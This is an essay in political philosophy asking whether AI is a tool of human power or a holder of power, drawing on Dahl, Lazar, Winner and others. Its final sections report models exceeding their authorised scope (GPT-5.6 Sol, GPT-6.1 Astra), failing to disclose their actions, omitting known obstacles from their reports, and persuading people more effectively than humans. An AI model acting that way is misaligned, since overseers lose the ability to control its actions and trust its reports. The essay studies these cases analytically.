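# Is AI an instrument of human power or a holder of power in its own right?

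## The question and the concepts of power it needs

Governments, banks, employers and online platforms now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a visa, a loan or a job interview, and what people find when they look something up. People usually call such systems "tools", and a tool has no power apart from the people who use it. Political philosophers and writers on AI governance disagree about whether the word fits every AI system, now or in the future. They are debating whether the power that comes with these systems belongs to the people behind them, to the systems themselves, or possibly to nobody.

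*The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) describes a loan officer who tells an applicant, "There is nothing I can do," after a computer program turns down the application. Loan officers used to make such decisions, but this one's role is ceremonial. Her words make the refusal legally valid, but she does not decide the outcome. The paper concludes that the bank has ceded the locus of power to the program. By the paper's own account, though, the applicant can still seek redress from whoever is responsible for the program's use, and somebody can rewrite, retrain or retire the software. A manager who can do that has not obviously given up any power.

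On the *instrument view*, AI has no power of its own, and all the power exercised through it belongs to people. In this case, those people might be the bank's managers or the firm that built the program. On the *holder view*, an AI system can itself have power that no person has, so the program might have a power over the applicant that nobody at the bank has. It is also possible that nobody holds this power, because the refusal may result from rules, incentives and old data that no one person chose, with neither the program nor any banker in control of the result.

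Choosing among these answers requires both facts about the bank and the program and a view of what power is, which people disagreed about long before AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination (2018) lists "Who, or what, can dominate?" first among its disputed questions.

### Power to and power over

*Power to* is the ability to bring about outcomes. The philosopher Peter Morriss treats power in roughly this way, as a capacity that its owner may never use. Someone who cannot draw but can now produce a decent illustration with an image generator has gained this kind of power, even if nobody else obeys them or gives way.

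*Power over* is a relation between parties. The standard starting point is *The Concept of Power*, a 1957 article by the political scientist Robert Dahl. In Dahl's example, a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do. Most people would think him mad if he claimed power over them, since they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic at an intersection does have power over the drivers, because they do something they would not otherwise have done.

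Dahl turned this idea into a measure. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the respondent does a certain thing if the actor takes a certain step, and *p*₂ the probability that the respondent does it if the actor does not take the step. The amount of power is then

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

A student of Dahl's has one chance in a hundred of reading a particular book over the holidays. A polite request does not change that chance, so *M*, the change in probability, is zero and Dahl has no power on that basis. A threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, and *M* is 0.98. Dahl adds that the actor's step must come before the response and be connected to it. The timing condition matters more than it seems to. He imagines a corporation whose president announces policies and gets instant compliance, but an investigator finds that the head of sales had proposed every one of them to the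 president beforehand.

The loan officer resembles that president. Her announcement has an effect, but the program produced its output first. If we treat her as the respondent, that output raises the probability that she refuses the loan from somewhere in the middle to nearly one. Earlier still, somebody chose what the program should predict and where to set the cut-off. We can use Dahl's measure to find influence at each of these points, but it doesn't specify how far back to trace it.

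Dahl's formula does not itself rule out a program as the actor. He confined power to relations among human beings, but mainly to keep his task manageable, and he granted that ordinary speech is looser. His measure does not depend on what the actor intends. He also distinguishes an actor from the *base* of the actor's power, meaning the resources the actor can exploit. An American president's base includes patronage and the veto. Dahl says a base is inert until someone exploits it. In these terms, the instrument view is that AI is part of somebody's base, and the holder view is that an AI system can be the actor.

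Theorists disagree about how "power to" and "power over" relate. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes two rival conceptions, one of which reduces all social power to power over others, while the other takes the power to effect outcomes as the core notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) lists theorists who regard power over as a special kind of ability, and others who think the two concepts are fundamentally different and warn against merging them. For AI, it matters more that a system can have one kind of power without much of the other. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins has much power to, but perhaps no power over anyone, while a crude credit-scoring rule with almost no capabilities may keep thousands of people from buying a house. Evidence that a system is highly capable therefore doesn't show that it,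 or anyone, has power over people.

### How power over works and how large it is

Dahl's definition covers only behaviour, and the loan case shows why that is too narrow. The refused applicant may do nothing differently, yet she is worse off. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) allows for this in *Automatic Authorities*, where he says that one party can have power over another by affecting the other's interests, options, or beliefs and desires.

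Lazar illustrates this with Alice, who wants a rival firm's secrets from Bob. If she breaks Bob's arm, she exercises power over him by that act alone, because she has harmed his interests. If she threatens to have his arm broken unless he talks, she changes his options, since he can no longer stay silent without risking a broken arm. If she shows him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, she influences his beliefs and, through them, what he wants, even if the evidence is sound. Power over others is not always wrong, but Lazar argues that it needs justification even when it does good.

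AI systems are involved in all of these. When an agency uses software to allocate housing or medical care, the software's output directly affects people's interests. A car lender can write its contract into software that disables the vehicle after a missed payment, which takes away one of the borrower's options. Search engines and recommender systems (the software that picks what to show each user) affect what people come to believe. Someone had to set up the system in each example, which makes the instrument view look strong. But the examples show how power reaches people and leave open who holds it.

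How much power there is depends, for Lazar, on its degree, its scope and its concentration.

*Degree* is how substantial and robust the effects on a person can be, including risks as well as actual harms. Power over whether someone lives is far greater than power over which advertisements she sees. The software that disables a car raises the lender's degree of power without making the penalty harsher, because debtors take a penalty more seriously when it is sure to follow than when it depends on an unreliable debt collector.

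*Scope* is how much of a person's life, and how wide a range of their choices, the power affects. A bank that can refuse someone a mortgage has power that is narrow in scope but fairly high in degree. If someone read, wrote, shopped and looked for work through a general-purpose assistant, whoever controlled the assistant would have power of much wider scope.

*Concentration* concerns how many people one party has power over. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will offend again. An individual could once influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts. The head of the company that makes COMPAS can now do so by choosing one mathematical definition of fairness over another. Small effects can also add up. Someone who can shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per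 cent has almost no power over any one of them but may still decide the election.

No formula combines these dimensions into one figure. Dahl met this problem when he compared his power over students with that of the New Haven police. He could get ten students to a Friday examination with near certainty, while the police could stop about half of the students parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought any answer to which of them had more power would be arbitrary. Claims that AI gives some party "more power" need the same caution. When a lender replaces a hundred loan officers with one program, its degree of power over any single applicant may not increase, but power becomes much more concentrated in whoever sets the cut-off.

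### Agents and structures

In the concepts discussed so far, the power holder is an agent of some sort. Many social theorists think that a social structure can also hold power, or that power can exist without a holder. Lazar describes social structures, roughly, as networks of roles, incentives, norms and shared beliefs that different people occupy at different times and that produce reliable patterns in what happens to them. These structures can have effects that everybody would describe as one person's power over the rest if one person had decided on them.

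Lazar nevertheless limits power to agents. He argues that structures often give some people power over others, but that only agents ultimately exercise it. He adds that other concepts can describe how structures distribute prospects and opportunities, but no other concept captures the relation of one agent having power over another. He presents this restriction as the most useful choice for his purposes and says he cannot settle the dispute. According to *Power and Luck* (2012), the political theorist Keith Dowding holds that agents have power within structures and that talk of the power *of* structures is redundant or misleading.

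The philosopher Sally Haslanger takes the other side, telling her students in a lecture handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Oppression* (2017), that the power in structural oppression "is not held by an individual but is diffused in a system". Her example is a democracy in which the majority keeps outvoting a minority although no tyrant rules. This is a weak example of power without a holder, because the majority consists of people who cast votes, and Haslanger grants in the handout that they hold power. In any case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes oppression by agents from oppression by structures and reduces neither to the other. Analyzing only individuals misses cases where the arrangement is the problem, but we still need to consider individuals to distinguish people who abuse a privileged position from people who merely occupy one.

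The political theorist Clarissa Hayward offers a better case in *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012), a written debate with the sociologist Steven Lukes. Until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on close to a third of new housing in the United States. Less than two per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans, and the agency rated a property favourably only if its neighbourhood was racially segregated. Officials plainly had power then and used it. By 2008, Hayward writes, no government agency discriminated in this way, but the pattern persisted because homeowners and towns that had grown up under the old rules went on protecting their property values and tax base. Nobody directed this, but people had made the arrangement and could change it, for instance by limiting what towns may decide alone about land use. Hayward considers that reason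 enough to analyse it as power.

Lukes disagrees, though his notion of agency is broad. He says agents can have power that they never use, or whose effects they do not intend, and can exercise power by doing nothing. But they must be able to act otherwise. In his view, someone whom a structure leaves no alternative is powerless and only transmits what the structure dictates. Lukes also fears that talk of structural power gives powerful people an excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Pentagon officials pointed to constitutional limits on sending troops, and commentators spoke of a "system failure". But a sheriff in Michigan ignored his governor's plea to wait for formal requests and sent a rescue team.

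Both sides can cite the loan applicant's case. Suppose that the bank's program learned from decades of lending records. Bridewell and colleagues point out that when the only available data reflect existing social bias, the most accurate model may perpetuate it. The refusal might then result partly from the actions of housing officials in the 1940s and millions of separate decisions about where to live, and very little from anything done by the bank's current staff. Hayward and Lukes close their debate with a similar scene from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer wants to know whom to shoot for flattening his house. The tractor driver has orders from the bank, the bank has orders from the East, and the driver concedes that there may be nobody to shoot. This kind of runaround is older than AI, which makes it harder to read every "there is nothing I can do" as a sign that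 a machine has taken charge.

The meaning of "nobody holds it" depends on which side is right. If only agents have power, and no agent could have made the outcome different, then the applicant faces a constraint, possibly an unjust one, but is not under anyone's power. If structures can exert power too, she is subject to a power that has no holder. This is usually called *structural power*, meaning the patterned effects of rules, roles and incentives that no single agent decides.

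Lukes and Hayward disagree in good part about how to use the word "power". Lukes accepts that people can criticise and change structural constraints without calling them power, and Hayward accepts that individuals must answer for what they do. But the choice of usage affects what an investigator looks for. An investigator who follows Lukes looks for someone who could have acted otherwise, and may miss harms that no such person caused. One who follows Hayward looks for rules to change, and may excuse a manager who could have overruled the program. AI makes that excuse easier, because "the system" the manager blames is now an actual product. Even if only agents can have power, AI may be more than an instrument, because a machine might turn out to be an agent in the relevant sense. Lazar thinks this is possible where a system operates beyond the effective control of the people who design and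 deploy it, meaning their practical ability to direct, correct or stop it.

### What depends on the answer

Morriss asked why anyone needs a concept of power. He answered that it serves practical, moral and evaluative purposes, and Hayward and Lukes take up his answer. Whether AI is an instrument of human power or a holder of power in its own right matters for all three purposes.

The practical purpose of the question is to find out who can do what, and so whom to restrain. If AI is only an instrument, limits on banks, software firms and public agencies will cover all the power involved. If some AI systems hold power themselves, a law that binds only their owners may fail, because the owners no longer control them. If nobody holds the power, restraining any one party changes little, and reform has to alter the incentives or the data that everyone works with.

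The moral purpose is to know whom to hold to account. Societies have ways to punish corporations but, as Bridewell and colleagues observe, no settled means of punishing a program. Blaming the software therefore holds no one to account. Lukes adds that officials can be politically responsible for fixing a problem they did not cause, simply because of the office they hold, so the applicant may still have someone to turn to when no culprit can be found.

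Morriss says that people evaluate a society by how far its citizens are free from the power of others and how far they have the power to meet their own needs. Human disempowerment could be a failure on either count. People might come under the power of AI systems, if such systems can hold any, or under the power of the few people who control them. They might also lose the power to shape their own economy, culture and government without anyone else gaining it, as in *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation.

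## The claim that tools are neutral and serve their users

The instrument view draws much of its appeal from an older idea about technology in general. This is the *value-neutrality thesis*, which holds that technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its uses have moral or political value. For example, a knife can peel an orange for someone who is starving or kill an innocent person, and most people would credit or blame whoever is holding it. The National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, applies the same idea to firearms in its slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people."

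Most academic philosophers of technology reject the claim that tools are neutral, but many other people take it for granted. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who writes that no object or algorithm is good or evil in itself and that what matters is how people use it. Joseph Pitt gives the fullest philosophical defence of the claim in his 2014 essay "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill".

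The slogan combines three claims. The *neutrality claim* is that artifacts, meaning objects that people make to perform some function, contain no values. The *action claim* is that whatever someone does with an artifact is that person's own doing. The *power claim* is that any power an artifact confers goes to its user. Pitt argues for the first two. People tend to assume the power claim without argument, although it bears most directly on whether AI is an instrument of human power. Even if the power claim is false, AI could still be such an instrument, because the power could belong to people other than the user.

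### Pitt's argument

Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, where the endorsement motivates them to act. He accepts that people build things with ends in mind but denies that their values end up in the things. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. If artifacts contain values in more than a trivial sense, it must be possible to identify those values empirically from the artifacts.
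2. It is not possible to identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. Therefore artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt doesn't explicitly defend the demand that values be identifiable. Miller traces it to Pitt's pragmatism, which holds that a distinction means nothing unless drawing it makes some tangible difference to people's lives.

To show that nobody can locate values in an artifact, Pitt imagines asking someone to point to the value in the plans for a highway overpass. If they point to the height of the overpass, they have found a number, like the depth of the roadbed and many others in the plans. They can't find a value in the finished bridge either, because it consists of stone and pavement, and a value has no colour or weight. People also disagree about what an artifact stands for. The president of Virginia Tech may see the university's football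 stadium as a symbol of prestige, while a player sees a step towards a professional career. Pitt asks whose values the stadium contains, if it contains any.

The words "trivial sense" are a reply to an objection. Engineers who choose between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper, less certain one must weigh safety against cost, so their values affect the ceiling. Pitt agrees, but he thinks values affect every human decision this way, in science as much as in engineering, so the point is not specific to technology.

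Pitt defends the action claim separately, by attacking the motives for denying it. In his view, machines do not make anyone do anything, and people who blame them are evading responsibility for their own choices. He had the same worry in an earlier book, *Thinking About Technology*, where he defined technology as "humanity at work". Reviewing that book in *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of "Thinking about"*, Allchin (2000) reports that Pitt objected to people who treat technology as something with intentions of its own. Allchin welcomes the emphasis on human beings but asks which ones Pitt means, since some people control the resources that go into a technology and some have the power to change it. Pitt could be right about values without having told us who those people are.

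### Power that bypasses the user

The power claim can be false even if the neutrality claim is true. Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes a clear case. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines in the foundry of his Chicago reaper factory, at an estimated cost of $500,000. He was fighting a union of iron moulders at the time, and he wanted the machines to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organised the union's local branch. Unskilled workers could operate the machines. They produced worse castings at a higher cost than before, and the factory abandoned them after three years, but by then McCormick had destroyed the union.

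Pitt could have taken those machines apart without finding a value in them. The people who used them, in the ordinary sense, were unskilled labourers who gained no obvious power over anybody. The owner gained the power without having to touch a machine.

Someone could reply that McCormick was the real user, because he used the machines to break the union. But if "the user" means whoever gains power from an artifact, the power claim is true by definition and can't help anyone find out who gained power. It is better to keep the ordinary meaning and accept that the claim is sometimes false. A modern example is a car that a lender can disable after a missed payment, which gives the lender power over the borrower who drives it.

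Guns make the claim that tools give power to their users look stronger than it is, because the person holding the gun usually does gain power. According to *On Guns and other Devices*, an essay that rejects neutrality, aristocratic rule in feudal Japan depended on skill with the sword, which the upper class learned from childhood. A gun allowed an untrained commoner to kill a samurai. The Tokugawa government, which ruled from the seventeenth century, collected the guns and brought the gun makers under its control. Guns were a threat to its rule largely because they gave power to anyone who used them.

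Even a gun's power depends on how well armed other people are. The same essay attributes colonial rule partly to Europeans alone having large numbers of firearms and people trained to use them. When such weapons became cheap and common elsewhere, a European soldier with a rifle could still do everything he had before, but he had lost most of his advantage.

### The bridges of Long Island

Winner's best-known example concerns Robert Moses, who directed the building of roads, parks and bridges in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. About two hundred overpasses on Long Island were unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. Winner, relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, wrote that Moses chose the height to keep buses off his parkways. Poor people and black people, who usually travelled by public transport, would then find it harder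 to reach Jones Beach, his public park.

If the story is true, it is a problem for the action claim as well as the power claim. The motorists who used the parkways to reach the beach did nothing to bring about the exclusion and may not have known about it. Winner concludes that people who think only about tools and their uses will miss what a designer has already decided. He thinks a design can also exclude people without anyone intending it. Buses, buildings and pavements kept many disabled Americans out of public life, mostly because designers had neglected their needs.

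The facts of the Moses case are in dispute. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that Caro's account rested on interviews with two men. Only one, Moses's engineer Sidney Shapiro, reported an instruction from Moses to build low. The other, a regional planner, had measured some of the bridges himself and inferred the motive. Joerges adds that American parkways almost always excluded buses and trucks, and that Long Island had a railway and many ordinary roads, so black New Yorkers had other ways to reach the beaches. American civil engineers who wrote to him explained the low bridges by the ban on commercial traffic and the high cost of raising them.

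Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had long doubted the story, later took measurements to compare 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked* reports that Moses's were substantially lower and that Campanella concluded Shapiro had told the truth. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives his average for the eastbound side as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges lower than eight feet.

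These measurements counter part of Joerges's case, because a ban on buses that applied to nearly all parkways cannot explain why Moses built lower bridges than others who worked under the same ban. But low bridges could have had some other purpose, and the evidence for the racial motive still depends heavily on what one engineer remembered decades later. The evidence that the bridges kept people from the beach is weaker still. Their height would matter much to whether buses got through only if somebody lifted the ban, so while the ban was in force, the low bridges gave Moses almost no power on Dahl's measure.

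### Miller's and Heyndels's objections

That last possibility is close to Miller's main argument, which is that values in technology are not trivial, because artifacts last. Officials can repeal a rule quickly, but a bridge may stand for generations after its builder's attitudes have gone out of favour. Making the New York subway accessible to disabled people would now mean digging up much of it, though the original designers could have made it accessible fairly easily. Software can be just as hard to change. In 2016, computers from the 1970s with eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the American nuclear arsenal. The programmers of such systems have usually left, and organisations hesitate to replace code that nobody fully understands.

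Pitt could answer that laws and customs also outlive the people who made them. Miller accepts that entrenched practices are hard to change but thinks that old technology poses its own difficulties, such as lost knowledge and the cost of rebuilding everything connected to it. This seems right, but it establishes less than Miller wants. It shows that a designer's choice can affect people for a long time, which Pitt can accept without agreeing that the value is in the concrete itself.

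Under Miller's test, an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, certain physical features are necessary to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. A city bench with high bars between the seats passes, assuming the bars have no good purpose except to stop homeless people from lying down. The test is useful partly because an artifact can fail it. Miller accepts Winner's account of the bridges for the sake of argument, but if Joerges's engineers were right about cost, the bridges would fail the test. Campanella's comparison makes the innocent explanations less likely.

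Miller also rejects the action claim. He says technology does make people do things, and one of his examples is a workplace toilet with an uncomfortable seat, which gets employees back to their desks sooner. Pitt would presumably reply that the employer does this by means of the seat. That is a fair reply, but he would then have to give up the power claim, because the employee is the one using the toilet.

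Heyndels agrees with Miller that Pitt is wrong but thinks Miller objects to the wrong part of Pitt's argument. Miller had argued that values need not be identifiable, since many work because people fail to notice them. Heyndels answers that something can be hard to notice and still be identifiable. Someone who can't program can't tell from a social media platform's source code whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a programmer might. Miller has no example of an artifact containing a value that nobody could identify, which he would need to refute Pitt's demand.

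Heyndels argues that Pitt wrongly assumes an artifact is only a physical object. A complete physical description of a hammer gives its mass and shape but not its function, so it can't explain how a hammer can be a bad one or malfunction. Researchers identify functions empirically, as when biologists work out what an organ does or historians work out why somebody built something. Heyndels says that an artifact embodies a bad value when its original purpose is morally bad and most people use it for that purpose. If later users put it to different purposes, the value can change. He also allows for unintended functions. In 2009, an HP camera followed a white woman's face but not a black man's, and he counts such products as contributing to inequality even when the designers meant no harm.

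The dispute over the Moses bridges supports Heyndels on this point. Caro and Joerges disagreed about what the bridges were for, and they argued from evidence, some of which came from the bridges themselves. Pitt is right that a height on a plan is only a number, but it becomes informative when compared with the heights of 20 other bridges.

Pitt could still reply that Campanella learned something about Moses, not about a value residing in the stone, and that "the bridge embodies racism" is shorthand for a fact about the people who planned it. Heyndels himself says that the values in artifacts derive from what people intend or culpably fail to notice. Both therefore trace the values to people, and their remaining disagreement is mostly about how to describe artifacts.

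### Where the critics place the power

Refuting the neutrality claim does very little to support the view that AI holds power in its own right. In the critics' main examples, the power belongs to someone other than the user: Moses, McCormick, or the firm that furnished the toilets. Heyndels warns against using his conclusion to shift responsibility onto a non-human agent. According to *On Guns and other Devices*, the fact that technical choices embody values is a reason for political authorities, not technical experts, to have the final say over those choices.

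Winner's tomato harvester is a harder case, because he knew of nobody who thought its developers had intended the losses that followed. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picked a whole field in one pass and cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. The gains went to the very large growers, whose interests agricultural research had favoured for decades.

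Winner also considers a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular arrangement of power whoever owns them. Friedrich Engels made it in 1872 against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority. He argued that even if workers owned the cotton mill, they would have to keep fixed hours and obey whoever coordinated the work, because the steam engine set the pace. He even called the machinery of a big factory more despotic than any small capitalist. The mill needs a manager, just as the atom bomb, Winner's clearest case, needs a strict chain of command. If Engels is right, adopting a technology can commit a society to giving somebody authority. That is a more modest claim than the holder view, because the authority goes to the manager and not to the steam engine.

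The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further than most critics. As Miller reports, he argues that when one person shoots another, the agency lies in the combination of person and gun, because holding a gun turns someone into a potential gunman. Miller doubts that this is true of everyone. He carried an M-16 for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Even if Verbeek is right, the combination includes a person, so it isn't an example of power that no person has.

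The philosopher David Morrow argues against neutrality without assuming that anyone has bad intentions. According to an article published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, his argument is that technology makes certain options easier, and choices that are harmless one at a time can then do great damage together. Overfishing is difficult with a rod and easy with industrial gear. Each fisherman takes a little more, for ordinary reasons, and the stock collapses. The article leaves open whether this clears the fishermen of blame, since those who understand the problem and overfish anyway seem to deserve some. Even if it does clear them, no agent chose the outcome. That fits the idea of structural power, if structures can have power at all, but it doesn't mean that the fishing gear has power.

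The same IEET article mentions that a technology could also fail to be neutral by developing preferences of its own and acting on them. The article described AI as close to this but not there yet. The view that AI holds power in its own right needs this kind of argument. Arguments about bridges and benches can't support that view, because they concern what people have built into things that do not act.

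### AI as a tool

People who call AI a tool today are usually answering someone who says it no longer is one. Anoush Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, replies to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari had said in a television interview that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself, and that it could take power away from us. Margaryan calls this an error. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on what it is doing, which machines cannot currently do. She also rejects calling AI a "collaborator", because collaboration requires partners of similar standing. When people speak as if agency had passed to machines, she thinks it would be more accurate to say that it had passed to those who design and control them.

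This part of Margaryan's claim is descriptive and could turn out to be false. Her word "currently" limits it to the systems of August 2025, and it also depends on her strict definition of agency. Harari seems to have a weaker notion in mind. A system that cannot reflect on itself might still make decisions that its owners could not reverse, so the two may disagree partly about what "agency" means.

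Margaryan also writes that AI should remain firmly under human control, which is a policy recommendation rather than a claim about what AI is. She cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should make AI systems into intelligent tools that help people to flourish, not into proxies for human agency. It would be pointless to recommend that hammers remain tools, because they can't become anything else. The advice makes sense for AI only if AI systems could stop being tools, or if people might come to treat them as something more. Someone who accepts the holder view and fears that future systems will have power of their own has an especially strong reason to support the policy. Wanting AI to be a tool therefore doesn't imply believing that it can be nothing else.

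In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology in the way that electricity and the internet are. They separate this thesis into a description of present systems, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. Each needs its own support. Evidence about how existing systems work can support the description without settling the prediction. If the prediction failed, people might want to follow the prescription even more but find it much harder to do so.

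Keeping AI a tool would also not settle whose tool it is. Margaryan pictures a person using AI to reach their own goals, which assumes that a tool gives power to its user. McCormick's moulding machines were tools and stayed firmly under human control for as long as he had them, but the men who worked them did not have that control. An assistant that millions of people use every day could likewise remain a tool in every sense Margaryan intends and give most of its power to the company that runs it.

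## When an AI system would count as holding power

Lazar offers a rough test of whether a system that might act, unlike a bridge or a bench, has power of its own. He says that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. A may be a person, a company or a computer program.

A flood affects people substantially, but we do not say that it has power over them, because it has no alternatives. Lukes made a similar point about people who have no choice because of a structure. The condition about control covers a different case, in which A has alternatives but another party chooses among them and therefore holds the power. Lazar treats these conditions as separate from whether a system is conscious or a moral agent, so being certain that chatbots have no inner life is not enough to refute the view that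 AI holds power.

### Substantial effects on people

The effect is obvious when software turns down a loan or disables a car, but harder to show for systems that only talk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments, in which 6,923 people held a total of 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI model that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders raised agreement by about 13 points compared with the control group, more than any group of human persuaders did.

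| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had considerable help. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Before the final attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

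The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

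The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A two-point shift is small for one person, though it could matter in a close election, and nobody has yet tested whether the effect builds up over repeated conversations. The participants were paid volunteers, and people who would not sign up for such conversations may respond differently. The human persuaders were all strangers to the participants,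 so the AI's lead may not extend to people they already know and trust.

Even with these limits, the experiments show that current models can substantially affect what people believe, at least for a while. But they do not show that the models had power of their own, because the researchers assigned the positions and told the models to argue with facts. Any power over the participants therefore seems to have belonged to the researchers.

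### What "could do otherwise" means for a trained model

Lazar's test needs an ordinary sense of "could do otherwise". If the phrase meant that nothing earlier had fixed the outcome, it would be unclear whether people can do otherwise either.

Random variation in its output is not enough for an AI system to count as holding power. Chatbots usually pick each word partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers, but dice also give varying results and have no power over gamblers. A similar problem affects the argument of *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, an article on the philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault held that power exists only over those who are free to act in more than one way, and that what people have over things is mere "capacity". The article argues in response that generative AI resists its users, because it always produces something beyond what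 they asked for. This may show that users do not fully determine the output, but it doesn't show that the system selected that output over another.

A model also doesn't count as holding power just because its developer could have trained it differently, since that choice was the developer's, not the model's.

A better reading is that the system selects among several behaviours in light of its circumstances. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees. A system may represent the behaviours open to it, estimate how well each would serve a goal, select one, plan a series of steps, and learn when the result differs from its prediction. It may do this with more or less outside intervention. A motion-sensitive light switch has only a fixed response. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has a little more agency.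 An AI agent, which carries out tasks through actions such as running programs or sending messages, has much more.

An experimenter can test whether a system has alternatives in this sense by keeping its goal the same and changing the circumstances, for example by blocking or forbidding the obvious route. A system passes if it switches to another route, or if it gives up a route that would have worked because that route is forbidden. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, describes a related test of whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond what they have permission to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went outside the authorised target 48 per cent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Sol's nearly even split suggests that both courses were open to it, though we cannot tell from the percentage alone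 whether the limit on its authority affected which one it took.

Chai and Railton note that people still set the final goals of most AI agents, which can choose only their sub-goals and plans. This limits the power these systems could have but does not rule it out. Similarly, a debt collector who has no say over whom to pursue can still choose between a polite letter and a threat.

Power may not require intention, which Margaryan thinks current machines lack. People can have power whose effects they do not intend, as Lukes holds. Lazar says that those who structure what billions of people see online have extraordinary power even if they have no particular wish to change anyone's behaviour. Those who think power requires intention can rightly answer that these people are at least capable of intending things, but it is not clear why that should matter to the people affected. If a system selects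 whatever means will produce a result, and tries another when one fails, a person in its way is just as vulnerable whether or not the system has intentions in the full sense.

### Levels of effective control

People can control a single act of an AI system by approving, blocking or reversing it. They can control its general behaviour by training it, instructing it or changing its rules. They can also control whether it runs at all. Having one kind of control does not guarantee having the others, so each needs its own evidence. Control over a single act depends on whether anyone would notice it in time to block or reverse it, and control over general behaviour depends on whether new training or instructions produce the intended change.

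Hackenburg and colleagues ran into this difference when they tried to make the AI write messages of human length. The models followed the instruction only loosely, with some consistently writing too much and others too little. The researchers reset each model's target every day so that its average length would match the debaters'. This gave them good control over the average but poor control over the length of any particular message.

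OpenAI had a more serious version of the problem in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI shelved the release, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to trade off persistence on difficult tasks against avoiding unsafe or unauthorised steps. A developer with full control over the model's general behaviour could have made it persistent without making it more likely to take such steps.

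OpenAI did control release, and it used that control. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company brought out a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model and a smaller one released with it. Both did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI was willing to sell the new model even though it did not behave in every respect as the company would have liked.

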